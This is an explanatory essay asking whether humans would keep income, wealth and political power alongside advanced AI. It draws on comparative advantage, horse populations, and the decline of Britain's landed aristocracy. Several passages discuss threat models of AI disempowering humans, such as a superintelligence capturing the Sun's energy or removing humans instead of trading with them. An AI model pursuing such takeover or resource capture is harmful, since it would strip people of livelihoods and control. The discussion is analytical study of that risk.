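Economists have long argued that the weaker party nearly always has something worth buying. The argument goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Their gains depend on what each gives up to produce a thing, which economists call its opportunity cost. Suppose an AI system and a human can each spend an hour on designs or on repairs.

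| Worker | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but it could produce two designs in the time it takes to do one repair. Suppose the two agree to swap one design for one repair. The human spends the hour on two repairs and receives two designs, instead of the one they could have produced in that time. The AI system gives up two designs for two repairs, which would have taken it as long as four designs. Both are better off, and the human has a comparative advantage in repairs despite being five times slower at them.

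Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this idea to medicine. An AI system that works on a case needing a lot of context and judgement uses computing power that could have diagnosed thousands of other scans. It therefore makes sense to leave such cases to radiologists, whose time has fewer good alternative uses.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade of this kind could help keep the peace. They say that under present law, humans and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Rights to make contracts and hold property would let AI systems trade with humans, and a party that expects years of profitable trade has something to lose from a war. Assadi notes that their proposal, unlike his own, assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour.

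Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not determine how much the human earns. Suppose the AI system, with its chips, electricity and robot arms, costs $100 an hour to run. Its repairs cost $10 each, so a human who does two an hour can charge up to $20. If the running cost drops to $1 an hour, a repair costs 10 cents and the human can earn at most 20 cents an hour. The human still has a comparative advantage in repairs, since an hour spent designing would bring in only 5 cents, but neither wage would cover $10 a day for food and a room.

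Running costs could fall that far because software is easy to copy. In the first version of the example, the AI system paid for repairs because every hour it spent on them was an hour lost to designing. A human expert has the same problem, but the owner of an AI system can start a second copy to do the repairs while the first carries on designing. Instead of giving up two designs for each repair, the owner pays a tenth of what the extra copy costs to run for an hour, and no human can charge more than that for the same job.

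Copies of an AI still need hardware and power. If chips and electricity stay scarce, an extra copy stays expensive and human labour keeps more of its value. Econlib's argument depends on this scarcity. Optimists sometimes seem to assume that AI labour will be plentiful enough to make everything cheap, yet scarce enough that employers still need people. Scarcity could also hurt humans, who would have to compete with data centres for electricity and land.

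Very low wages might be bearable if AI made food and housing just as cheap, but comparative advantage does not ensure that either. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The forum's discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the present-day example of Africa, where about 20 per cent of people are undernourished and a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

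Horses are the standard example of what can happen to workers in this position. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. In principle there was always some job in which a horse's disadvantage against a tractor was smallest, but that job did not pay for the horse's hay and pasture. Unlike horses, humans can own property and vote for governments that will support them, so people need not starve if wages collapse. But they would then live on property or public support rather than on what they could sell to AI.

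In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence building a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045 per cent of that energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Humans might not be able to trade their labour for the sunlight either, because a superintelligence could probably use that sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than the whole Earth could.

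A superintelligence with even a slight regard for humans might leave the gap anyway, much as rich people give some money away. Yudkowsky's point about trade does not depend on whether it would. The textbook example compares trading with a neighbour to leaving the neighbour alone, but omits the option of removing the neighbour and using the land more productively. The stronger side can gain more from taking the land than from trading, even when trade would benefit both sides.

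Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in the long run depends on humans keeping some advantage. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, *AI rights for human safety*, they suggest that "cost disease" might help humans keep one. As factories became more productive during the twentieth century, manufactured goods got cheaper and a growing share of spending went to services such as health care and education, where productivity rose more slowly. If there were something only humans could provide, spending might shift towards it in the same way. Companionship, live entertainment and professional sport are plausible candidates. However, it is mostly humans who care whether a footballer is human, and they would need an income to buy tickets. Such jobs could move money among humans without giving AI systems any reason to trade with them.

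### Living alongside a stronger species

Some people doubt that AI would destroy or enslave humans even if it had no use for their labour, because species with very different powers often live side by side. Some relationships benefit both sides, as when bees pollinate crops and beekeepers look after the hives. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. In other cases the two sides avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and nobody tries to exterminate jellyfish. Humans have no conscious dealings with most species, including nearly all plankton. Those who doubt the threat add that greater power makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as extermination, so they see no reason why it should lead to worse outcomes.

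The beneficial relationships are less reassuring when one side controls the terms. Farm animals now outweigh all wild mammals more than ten times over, so measured by total weight, no mammals have benefited more from being useful to humans. But they have no say in how they live or when they die, which in Bales's terms is closer to domination than to partnership.

Avoidance and indifference do little harm to jellyfish and plankton because people have little use for the places where they live. Counting species makes human power look mostly harmless because so many species live where few people want to build or farm. People were largely indifferent to chimpanzees too, but chimpanzees fared worse because they lived on land that people wanted.

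Sloths, which came up briefly in Filan's conversation with Assadi, are a useful test of how human indifference affects animals, because people are about equally indifferent to all six species. According to a note in the transcript, four species are doing fine, one is vulnerable and one is critically endangered. The last two happen to live in places with much less room. The vulnerable species lives in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, most of which people have cleared, and the critically endangered one lives on a single small island off Panama.

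As humans grew more powerful, they did not find it easier to avoid chimpanzees. Roads and chainsaws made it cheaper to clear forest, and a growing population wanted more cleared land. An indifferent AI would be dangerous in the same way if its demand for land and energy grew with its abilities.

Assadi granted that the deforestation threatening sloths is not natural, but added that sloths cannot negotiate a reservation for themselves because they cannot understand land ownership. Humans can do both, and they already own the land. Someone whose labour is worth 20 cents an hour might still own a field that a data centre needs, and could charge a high price for it as long as somebody enforced the title.

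## What industrialisation did to the landed aristocracy

Europe's landed aristocrats lost their dominance even though they owned land that other people needed and governments mostly enforced their titles to it. An essay from May 2024, later reposted on LessWrong, made them the fallen elite that people in the AGI debate most often use as a comparison. According to the essay, a small landowning class held almost all the capital in nearly every society before the Industrial Revolution and also controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, that class had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

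The author attributes the aristocracy's decline to new kinds of capital that landowners mostly did not own, and expects AI to dilute human wealth in a similar way. Britain is the best place to check the history before asking whether that explanation applies to AI, because it industrialised first, had no revolution while doing so, and left unusually good records of who owned what.

### Land's share of the nation's wealth

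*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) estimates that farmland in Britain and France, including improvements such as drainage, was worth four to five years of national income around 1700. According to *The Metamorphoses of Capital*, a set of lecture notes on Piketty's work, this was nearly two thirds of all national capital. Housing was worth about one year of income, and all other capital, such as ships and workshops, about another.

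Historians' estimates suggest that aristocrats and gentry owned roughly two thirds of England's farmland around that time. Since farmland made up about two thirds of the nation's wealth, their share of it came to a little under half of the total. "Almost all the capital" is therefore too strong for Britain, though no other group owned nearly as much.

By 2010 farmland was worth less than a tenth of one year's national income. Total wealth had not shrunk in proportion. Piketty and Zucman find that it stayed between six and eight years of national income from 1700 to 1914, with no obvious trend, while houses, machines, offices and foreign investments replaced farmland. They warn that the early figures are too rough for fine comparisons, but estimates by many authors give the same general picture.

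Another set of estimates for Britain shows when the change happened. It counts farm buildings and equipment separately from land, so its figure for 1700 is lower.

| Year | Value of land (£ million) | All national wealth (£ million) | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 199 | 463 | 43% |
| 1750 | 310 | 611 | 51% |
| 1800 | 851 | 1,623 | 52% |
| 1850 | 1,290 | 3,490 | 37% |
| 1870 | 1,371 | 5,632 | 24% |

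Landowners did very well in the first few decades of industrialisation. Land's share of national wealth was slightly higher in 1800 than in 1750, because a growing population needed food and Britain could not yet import much of it. Rents had also long been rising relative to wages, a trend that reversed only in the nineteenth century, so aristocrats in 1800 would have had little financial reason to worry about cotton mills.

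Between 1800 and 1870 land's share of national wealth fell by more than half, even though the value of land rose by about 60 per cent. Inflation doesn't explain the rise, since prices were generally higher in 1800, a war year, than in 1870. Land's share fell because other forms of wealth grew much faster. Factories, railways, houses and other fixed capital rose from 28 to 53 per cent of the total, and overseas assets from 5 to 14 per cent. In this period landowners became poorer only relative to others, and most were richer than their grandparents had been.

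### Cheap grain from overseas

Farmland began to lose value in the 1870s. Railways opened up the American prairies and steamships made Atlantic shipping cheaper, so wheat from Kansas could undersell wheat from Norfolk. O'Rourke's *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* shows that the gap between American and British grain prices narrowed sharply as transport costs fell, although prices elsewhere in Europe moved less. The price of English wheat fell from nearly 57 shillings a quarter (a little over 200 kilograms) in 1877 to less than 23 shillings in 1894. By 1913 wheat cost about the same in England as in Chicago.

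The two prices converged near the American level, rather than halfway between, because settlers had almost unlimited new land to plough. Extra demand from Europe brought more acres into use without raising the price the average American farmer received.

When the price of grain falls, rent falls by a larger proportion, because rent is what remains after the farmer has paid for everything else. Suppose an acre produces £8 of wheat and costs £6 to farm, including the farmer's own living. The landlord can charge up to £2. If the price of wheat drops by 15 per cent, the crop brings in £6.80 and the most the landlord can charge is 80 pence, a fall of 60 per cent. In practice farmers reduced the loss by switching to cattle and dairying. Rents in the wheat counties of the south and east commonly fell by a third or more over the next two decades, and by much less in the dairy country of the north-west.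 Places with good wheat soil also lost population and property value relative to other places.

Other prices were falling too, so rents fell less in real terms than in pounds. But many estates had mortgages, and most owed allowances to widows and younger children under family settlements. These payments were all fixed in pounds. An owner who collected £10,000 in rent and owed £5,000 in fixed payments had £5,000 to live on. If his rent fell to £7,000, he had only £2,000. Two landowners with the same acreage could therefore fare very differently in the depression, depending on how much their fathers had borrowed.

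The size of these losses depended on policy as well as technology. O'Rourke found that cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe and that tariffs raised them again. France and Germany taxed imported grain. Britain did not, so its landlords lost more than they had to. A Parliament full of landlords had repealed Britain's grain tariffs, the Corn Laws, in 1846, and by the 1880s millions of urban voters wanted cheap bread.

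### Taxes, war and votes

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Politics had much to do with what happened to them over the next eighty years. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8 per cent, which rose to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Two deaths in quick succession, a real danger in wartime, would leave an estate taxed at 40 per cent with only 36 per cent of its original value. Owners could reduce the bill by giving property away early or putting it in trust, and from 1925 farmland was taxed at a lower rate, so the headline rates exaggerate what the largest landowning families paid.

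The House of Lords, where hereditary peers had a majority, could veto bills until 1911. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised death duties and taxed land. The Liberal government won two elections over the dispute, and the King agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones if necessary. The Lords then gave up the veto by 131 votes to 114. After that they could only delay bills, in most cases for about two years.

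The First World War killed about one in five of the peers and peers' sons who served, compared with about one in eight of all servicemen. Landowners then sold a great deal of land. The historian F. M. L. Thompson suggested in 1963 that as much as a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. Later historians have argued that this is much too high, but many landlords certainly sold to their tenants. The share of farmland in England and Wales held by farmers who owned their land rose from about 11 per cent in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1927.

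David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), treats these sales as part of the collapse of a class. That is fair for the class as a whole, but selling land did not necessarily make a landlord poorer. Wartime food prices had raised the price of farms. Rents brought in perhaps 3 per cent of that price a year, while government bonds paid 5 per cent. A landlord who sold £100,000 of land and bought bonds raised his annual income from £3,000 to £5,000. In 1921 the government dropped its guarantee of grain prices, prices collapsed, and the tenants who had borrowed to buy their farms bore the loss. Some aristocrats had sold at nearly the best possible time, though they gave up the local influence that came with owning the land.

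The twentieth-century losses also extended well beyond the aristocracy, to industrialists' heirs among others, and new machines did not directly cause the fall in dukes' wealth between 1910 and 1950. Piketty and Zucman break down the fall in Britain's national wealth, relative to income, over that period. Physical destruction in the wars accounts for only about 4 per cent, low national saving for 46 per cent, and falling asset values, including losses on foreign investments, for the other half. They attribute much of the fall in values to policies hostile to capital, which governments lifted from the 1980s. British assets lost about 1.9 per cent a year relative to other prices over those forty years, enough to cut the value of an unchanged portfolio by more than half.

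Land's share had fallen by 1870 mostly because other kinds of capital grew, at a time when death duties were still small and few people could vote. That growth was mainly due to technology, in the form of railways and factories. Cheap transport then lowered farm rents, though a tariff would have limited the fall. Taxation, war and the wider franchise explain most of what happened after 1910.

Death duties moved wealth from some humans to others. If humans as a whole are the aristocrats in the analogy with AI, a tax on rich humans that pays for poor humans' pensions costs the group nothing. So only the aristocracy's losses from technology have a clear counterpart, unless AI systems gain votes or legal rights and use them to tax their former owners.

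### The families that stayed rich

Industrialisation made some land far more valuable. In Britain the owner of a field generally owned the coal under it, so landowners in Durham, Yorkshire and South Wales collected a royalty on every ton a mining company dug up. Parliament voted in 1938 to nationalise these royalties and paid the owners about £66 million. Railway companies often paid well above the farm price for the strips of land they needed. The second Marquess of Bute built a dock at Cardiff, which opened in 1839 and helped turn a small town into one of the world's great coal ports.

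Families that owned urban land did best. The Grosvenors acquired fields and marsh on the edge of London through a marriage in 1677, and later generations turned them into Mayfair and Belgravia. They profited without needing to understand steam engines, because they owned land that growing numbers of rich people wanted to live on, and they let it on long leases instead of selling it. The present Duke of Westminster, their descendant, controls a fortune that press estimates usually put at around £10 billion.

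These incomes kept landowners among Britain's richest people well into the industrial era. The historian W. D. Rubinstein used probate records, which list what people owned when they died, to identify the very wealthy. The records left out land for most of the nineteenth century, so he added it from an official survey of the 1870s. He concluded that landowners made up more than half of the very wealthy until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Businessmen then overtook them, and the biggest business fortunes came more often from banking and commerce in London than from northern factories.

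Swedish records give a better picture of the whole class, including members who fell into obscurity. Erik Bengtsson and colleagues collected probate inventories for Swedish nobles who died around 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900. In 1750 the nobility made up less than 0.5 per cent of the population and held about 29 per cent of private wealth. The average noble was about sixty times richer than the average Swede, and nine in ten nobles were above that average. By 1900 the nobles' lead had shrunk and their wealth had become very unequal. A few great landowners still held some of the largest fortunes in the country, while a large minority of nobles were no richer than ordinary people.

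In Sweden, too, industry was only part of the cause of the nobility's decline. Until 1789 Swedish law reserved most of the best-protected land for nobles, and over the next two decades kings and parliaments opened it to everyone else. Sweden did not industrialise on a large scale until after about 1870.

The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins tracked the wealth at death of almost 19,000 people in England and Wales from 1858 to 2012, using surnames so rare that nearly everyone who shares one is probably related. Families that were rich in the nineteenth century were still richer than average five generations later. Clark and Cummins estimate that about 70 to 75 per cent of a family's wealth advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to the next generation.

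Even at 75 per cent persistence, the decline in a family's advantage compounds over generations. A family with 100 times the average fortune can expect about 32 times the average in the next generation, 7 times after three generations, and 3 times after five, which is enough of a fall to turn a magnate's descendants into comfortable professionals. Some critics also think that averaging over everyone with the same surname exaggerates how closely children follow their parents. The rich families with rare surnames included many brewers and bankers, so the result describes wealthy families in general and is only indirect evidence about aristocrats.

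Guy Shrubsole's *Who Owns England?* (2019) estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 per cent of England. The figure is uncertain because much of this land has not been sold for generations, and until recently owners had no duty to register it. Their share of the land is also a poor measure of their economic weight, because farmland is now such a small part of national wealth.

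Some of the surviving families benefited from patience or luck. Piketty and Zucman estimate that British asset prices rose about 0.9 per cent a year relative to other prices between 1950 and 1980, and 2.4 per cent a year over the next thirty years, which more than made up for the earlier slump. On average, families that kept their assets from 1910 to 2010 recovered their losses, while those that had to sell in 1940 to pay death duties missed the recovery.

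### Are the nobles' heirs still rich?

When the May 2024 essay appeared on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, so the essay's main example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that most of the nobility is gone, and that the first commenter had confused today's British peers with the far larger class of landowners who lived off rents before the Industrial Revolution.

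The second commenter wrote that eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, or about 2 per cent. The share ranged from about 7 or 8 per cent in Spain to 1 per cent or less in France and half of one per cent in Sweden. If even one person in a thousand still lived off rent from land, there would be about 68,000 such people in the United Kingdom and over 700,000 in Europe. The commenter contrasted this with the roughly 1,500 British nobles today, and doubted that most of them live that way.

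This calculation wrongly treats nobles and rentiers as the same people. Many Spanish, Polish and Hungarian nobles owned little, and some worked their own small farms, so counting titles overstates the size of the old rentier class in Spain. The same method understates it in England. When England and Scotland united in 1707, they had only 322 peers in total, but thousands of untitled gentry families lived on rents.

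The first commenter's evidence is flawed in a different way, because today's dukes come from the one line in each family that was meant to stay rich. In most British aristocratic families, the eldest son inherited both the title and the estate, and his brothers and sisters got a modest sum. The descendants of younger sons are far more numerous, but few people think of them as heirs to the nobility. Many surviving titles are also newer than the Industrial Revolution, because governments gave peerages to successful brewers, bankers and generals.

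The commenter who says the heirs did well and the one who says the class disappeared can both be right, because the first is talking about average wealth and the second about the number of families. For example, 1,000 landed families might each start with 100 units of wealth. Two centuries later, 200 of them have 500 units each, after inflation, and the other 800 have almost nothing left. The average is still about 100 units, even though four families in five have dropped out of the class. If the country's total wealth has grown tenfold in that time, the families' combined share of it has fallen by about 90 per cent.

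A third participant wanted a pie chart of what became of aristocrats during industrialisation. Nobody seems to have made one for Europe. The Swedish inventories come closest, and they look much like the example, with a few huge fortunes and many nobles whose wealth had become ordinary.

The average is a poor guide for someone deciding how to invest before AGI, since most people would care about their odds of being among the 200. The combined share is more useful for judging whether humans as a group would still matter, and by that measure the second commenter has the better case.

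### Whether political power went with the money

The aristocracy also came up in a dispute over whether humans could live on taxes and investments in an economy run by AI. One critic argued that this would require humans to keep control of the state, and that groups which lose all their economic power but keep their political power seem "rare or nonexistent". The critic gave the European aristocracy as an example.

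Britain's aristocracy never lost all its economic power, so its history is not a strict test of the claim. But its political dominance outlived its economic dominance by something like two generations. Land's share of national wealth had fallen to about a quarter by 1870, but landowners and their relatives held most seats in the House of Commons until the 1880s. Lord Salisbury, a marquess with some 20,000 acres, was prime minister as late as 1902, and the House of Lords kept its veto until 1911.

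The aristocracy lost its political power because other people got the vote. Parliament's reforms of 1867 and 1884 raised the electorate from under 1.5 million to more than 5 million, and another in 1918 raised it to about 21 million. Industrial growth contributed by filling the cities with workers and manufacturers who demanded representation. But the peers were still enormously rich when they lost their veto in 1911, and the heaviest taxes and the great land sales came later. Aristocrats therefore lost political power before they lost their absolute wealth, the opposite of the order the critic had in mind, and the loss of power made it easier for others to tax them.

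Swedish nobles also gave up formal power while they were rich. They had their own chamber of parliament until 1866, when a new system replaced it. Voting rights under that system depended on property and income, so the wealthiest nobles kept much of their influence.

The Junkers, the noble estate owners of eastern Prussia, are probably the best counterexample to the critic's claim. By 1900 German industry had far outgrown their estates, many of which were deep in debt. But Prussia's voting system gave extra weight to the largest taxpayers, rural districts had more seats than their population justified, and Junkers filled the senior ranks of the army and civil service. They used this position to obtain grain tariffs from 1879, which kept their rents up by making bread more expensive. The arrangement lasted until Germany lost the First World War. So a declining group can keep political power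 for decades and use it to slow its economic decline, provided it controls the institutions before the decline begins.

Humans would start in that position, since they hold every vote and every public office. Under the original plan, AI systems might support humans much as workers support pensioners. In the United States, by the plan's estimate, someone with a six-figure salary pays about a fifth of it to old people. Pensioners keep a lot of political power after they stop working. But workers also have a reason to pay that no AI system would share, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

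### Scoring the losses

The British record comes out very differently for each of the four kinds of loss.

| What the group could lose | What happened to Britain's landed aristocracy | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth | Very large loss, well under way by 1850 | Growth of other capital, then cheap grain |
| Absolute wealth | Gains until the 1870s; heavy losses for many families by 1950; large fortunes for some survivors | Falling rents, fixed debts, death duties and badly timed sales |
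| Control over decisions | Almost complete loss as a class, mostly between the 1880s and 1920s | Wider franchise and the end of the Lords' veto |
| Lives | No deaths attributable to losing their position; heavy casualties in 1914–18 | War |

The essay's historical claim holds up well for the first and third rows, but it exaggerates how much of the capital aristocrats owned to begin with and gives technology too much credit for their political defeat. The essay expresses little concern about absolute wealth, suggesting that it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago, because of modern medicine, travel and other comforts. That is likely true of comfort, but the tenants' descendants got the medicine too, so it is weak evidence that aristocrats did well out of the change.

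## How owners lose their share of a growing economy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a May 2024 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humanity with the landed aristocracy. It responds to people who expect humans to live on income from their capital in an economy where AI does the work. Millidge thinks humans' share of that economy would shrink towards nothing even if they owned all of it at the start and everyone stayed peaceful.

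His argument is mostly about where new wealth comes from in a fast-growing economy and who gets it. He also thinks owners have little control over the people who manage their property, but that would be a problem even if the owners' share never fell.

### Capital changes form

Before industrialisation, landowners knew roughly what a field would yield, and good fields did not yield vastly more than poor ones. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but the successful ones paid far better, and a successful mill owner could build a second mill. Industrialists who started with little could therefore overtake owners of thousands of acres. Beren expects a similar change with AI, in which computing power, AI systems and assets nobody can yet name earn much more than most of what people own today. Holding a lot of old capital might even be a handicap, because switching is costly and the new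 kinds of capital are hard to understand.

Ordinary homeowners may lose their share of a growing economy as owners of farmland did. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), in which Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Beren. A cheap house does not help produce robots, chips or electricity. Its value comes mainly from an ageing building or, in cities, from being near other people. The median American house price, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

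The new capital also loses value faster than land. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, so after five years they are worth about a sixth of their purchase price. A duke could hold the same field for a lifetime, but anyone who wants a constant share of the world's computing power has to keep buying chips.

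An owner can avoid these losses by selling the house and buying shares in whatever is growing. But the owner has to know what to buy, and has to sell before everyone else realises that houses are the wrong thing to own.

### Why nobody can buy a slice of everything

Investors can avoid guessing which companies will do well by buying an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to their size. Beren objects that most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from firms that aren't on any list because nobody has founded them yet. For example, a nobleman who bought a share of every business in Britain in 1780 would have owned no railways.

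Modern finance has only partly solved this problem. Nobody can buy a share of every new technology company, even just in Silicon Valley. Some venture capital funds come close, but outsiders find it hard to invest in them, and a saver who gets in through a pension fund pays a chain of middlemen. Some of the best new firms also hardly need investors. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one mill or mine and paid for the next from its profits. The founders of successful websites often kept much of their companies because they too hardly needed investors.

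In *Earnings Growth*, Bernstein and Arnott (2003) measured how much of a country's growth reaches existing shareholders. They compared growth in the whole economy with growth in dividends per share, which matters to someone who keeps the same shares. Between 1900 and 2000 the American economy grew by 3.3 per cent a year after inflation, but dividends per share grew by only 0.6 per cent. The average gap was 2.3 percentage points in seven countries that escaped serious war damage and 4.1 points in nine that did not. Of the 16 countries, only Sweden had almost no gap.

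The gap exists because new firms sell shares and old firms issue more. There were about five and a half times as many American shares at the end of 2001 as at the end of 1925. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that very fast technological change could dilute shareholders as badly as war did, because obsolete machinery is worth as little as destroyed machinery.

These figures describe investors who spend their dividends, so they support Beren less than they seem to. An American who did that from 1900 to 2000 would have less than doubled their dividend income while the economy grew about 26-fold. With dividends reinvested, the average return was 6.7 per cent a year, enough to multiply a holding more than 600 times before tax and fees. Savers' holdings could outgrow the economy partly because savers could use their dividends to buy the new shares.

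Not everyone could have done this at once, because so much extra saving would probably have lowered returns. The United States also had one of the century's better stock markets, although returns across all 16 countries still averaged 5.1 per cent, against economic growth of 2.8 per cent. Owners who save enough can offset the dilution caused by new firms.

Even so, newcomers have prospered. According to UCLA Anderson Review, America's self-made billionaires were worth about as much in 2003 as those who had inherited their money, and roughly twice as much by 2016. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) models an economy in which young firms displace old ones and a few innovators take a large part of the gains. In other work, Gârleanu and Panageas suggest that investors can protect themselves by owning things that new and old firms both need, such as real estate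 and commodities. The Grosvenors profited from London's growth in much the same way.

### Value that owners fail to capture

Humans could try to keep a larger share by jointly owning every data centre and charging AI-run businesses high prices for computing power. Beren argues that even this complete monopoly would fail to take everything the businesses earned, because it would need to know how much each one could pay.

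Suppose three AI-run businesses each want an hour on a machine that costs $10 an hour to run. The hour is worth $100 to one business, $60 to another and $30 to the last. An owner who knew this could charge each of them the full amount and make $160 after costs. An owner who must set a single price does best by charging $60 and makes $100. The business that values the hour at $100 then keeps $40, which it can invest in machines of its own.

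In Beren's account, feudal landlords captured nearly everything because the yield depended mostly on the land, which they understood, and tenants had nowhere else to go. Landlords understood factories much less well. A landlord with a fast stream on his estate could not tell how much a mill there would earn, so he didn't know how much rent the mill owner could pay. Competition between landlords also kept rents close to what a farmer would pay. Beren expects AI systems to have an even greater advantage than mill owners had, since they would run the new businesses and humans might barely understand them.

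The argument depends on the AI-run business being a separate party that keeps its profits. If the owner of the data centre also owns the business, that owner still gets the missing $40.

### What leakage does to a share

Beren says that even if incumbents lose only 1 per cent of new value to newcomers, their share shrinks in every round of growth until almost nothing is left. A short formula shows how fast this happens.

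Let S be the incumbents' share of total wealth and g the growth of the economy in one period, so that total wealth goes from 1 to 1 + g. If nothing leaked, incumbents would receive a share S of the new wealth. Leakage, L, is the fraction by which they fall short of that, so they actually receive (1 − L)S. Their wealth goes from S to S + (1 − L)Sg, and dividing by the new total gives their new share:

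new share = S × (1 + (1 − L)g) / (1 + g)

Suppose incumbents own all of an economy worth 100 and leakage is 50 per cent. If the economy doubles, they receive 50 of the new 100, so they own 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. If it doubles again to 400, their proportional share of the new 200 would be 150, but they receive half of that, 75. They then own 225 out of 400, or 56 per cent.

Bernstein and Arnott say the American economy grew roughly a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, or about ten doublings.

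| Leakage | Incumbents' share after ten doublings | Their wealth, as a multiple of what they started with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 |
| 25% | 26% | 269 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 |

The table applies the formula once per doubling. Smaller steps give owners lower shares because newcomers start earning on their gains sooner. The owners' share is then about 93 per cent with a leakage of 1 per cent and about 3 per cent with a leakage of 50 per cent.

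Beren is right that any constant leakage eventually reduces the incumbents' share to almost nothing. But at 1 per cent, the share takes 138 doublings of the economy to halve, which is nearly 2,800 years at the American economy's historical pace of one doubling every 20 years. There may not be room for so much growth. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, so an economy that grew in step with its energy use would need all of the Sun's output after 44 doublings. Even then, incumbents would still own about 80 per cent of the economy at this rate of leakage.

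His conclusion is much stronger if leakage is higher. He thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, though he gives no source. At 50 per cent leakage, they would hold a minority of the wealth after three doublings.

He also says that faster growth dilutes owners faster. The dilution does happen sooner, but under the formula ten doublings of the economy leave owners with the same share whether the doublings take two centuries or ten years. Beren expects the process to last decades or even centuries, and thinks that humans will probably live much better during it than they do now. The table shows how humans could live better while losing their share, since with a leakage of 50 per cent they become 58 times richer and own almost none of the economy.

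Leakage also depends on whether owners spend or reinvest their income. The American shareholder who spent every dividend had leakage of around 80 per cent, because their income grew less than a fifth as fast as the economy. The shareholder who reinvested them had negative leakage, meaning their share of the economy rose.

### Why the landowners did not save

By this reasoning, Britain's landowners could have kept up by saving and investing in industry. At first they had far more money than the industrialists, and mines, railways and canals needed land. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) model why so few of them took part in industry in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*.

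In the model, parents shape their children's patience and taste for leisure to suit the children's future circumstances. An artisan trains for years on little money and earns well only later. In the simulation, an artisan earns 1 in the first half of adult life and 2 in the second, while a labourer earns about 1.4 in both. Because people cannot easily borrow against later earnings, an artisan's child faces some lean years, which patience makes easier to bear. Artisans therefore have more reason than labourers to teach patience. A landowner's rents are much the same at every age and do not depend on work, so landowning parents teach their children to enjoy music and hunting instead.

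Patient children are also more likely to choose trades that reward patience, so the traits and the occupations reinforce each other. Families that start out identical come to differ over several generations. This makes little difference until the simulation introduces a technology that lets people build up industrial capital. Artisans invest in it immediately, but landowners keep living off their rents and soon fall behind.

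The artisans' grandchildren inherit a business and no longer depend on their own work, so parents start teaching them to enjoy leisure too, and the family's capital grows more slowly. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. The effect fits a study of 1,149 British business leaders, in which third-generation entrepreneurs accumulated wealth more slowly than founders did.

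Among the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, 85 per cent came from the middle class and 2.3 per cent from the peerage and gentry. The peerage and gentry made up only about 1.4 per cent of the population, so their share of founders was small relative to their wealth, not their numbers. In 1810 the average gentleman's estate was worth more than three times that of the average merchant or industrialist, but by 1875 it was worth 16 per cent less.

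Landowners also saved little in other ways. The urban middle classes bought most of the government's bonds and held most of the East India Company's shares. Many landowners borrowed instead, mainly to pay for a way of life that their rents did not cover. One observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two thirds of English land was mortgaged.

Doepke and Zilibotti also consider other explanations. Landowners may have lacked industrial skills, but so did many people who succeeded in industry, since 22 per cent of the industrialists had fathers who were farmers. Running an estate may have left landowners no time, but this cannot explain the choices of younger sons, who had no estate to run. Most Cambridge students came from landowning families, and in a sample of graduates from 1752 to 1849, none went into banking or business. Rents fell too late to be the cause, because rents per acre tripled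 between 1790 and 1878.

They find it harder to rule out snobbery. A gentleman might have liked business well enough but avoided it for fear of what other gentlemen would think, and they admit that this would look much the same in the records as a real taste for leisure. The law also made most large estates hard to sell, so many landowners would have struggled to move their wealth into industry even if they had wanted to. They could still have borrowed against the land and invested the money, but they spent most of what they borrowed.

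If Doepke and Zilibotti are right, landowners lost part of their share through their own habits, and owners with better habits might keep theirs. An owner with a competent AI adviser wouldn't need to be patient, because they could tell the adviser to reinvest everything and then not interfere.

### The opposite prediction

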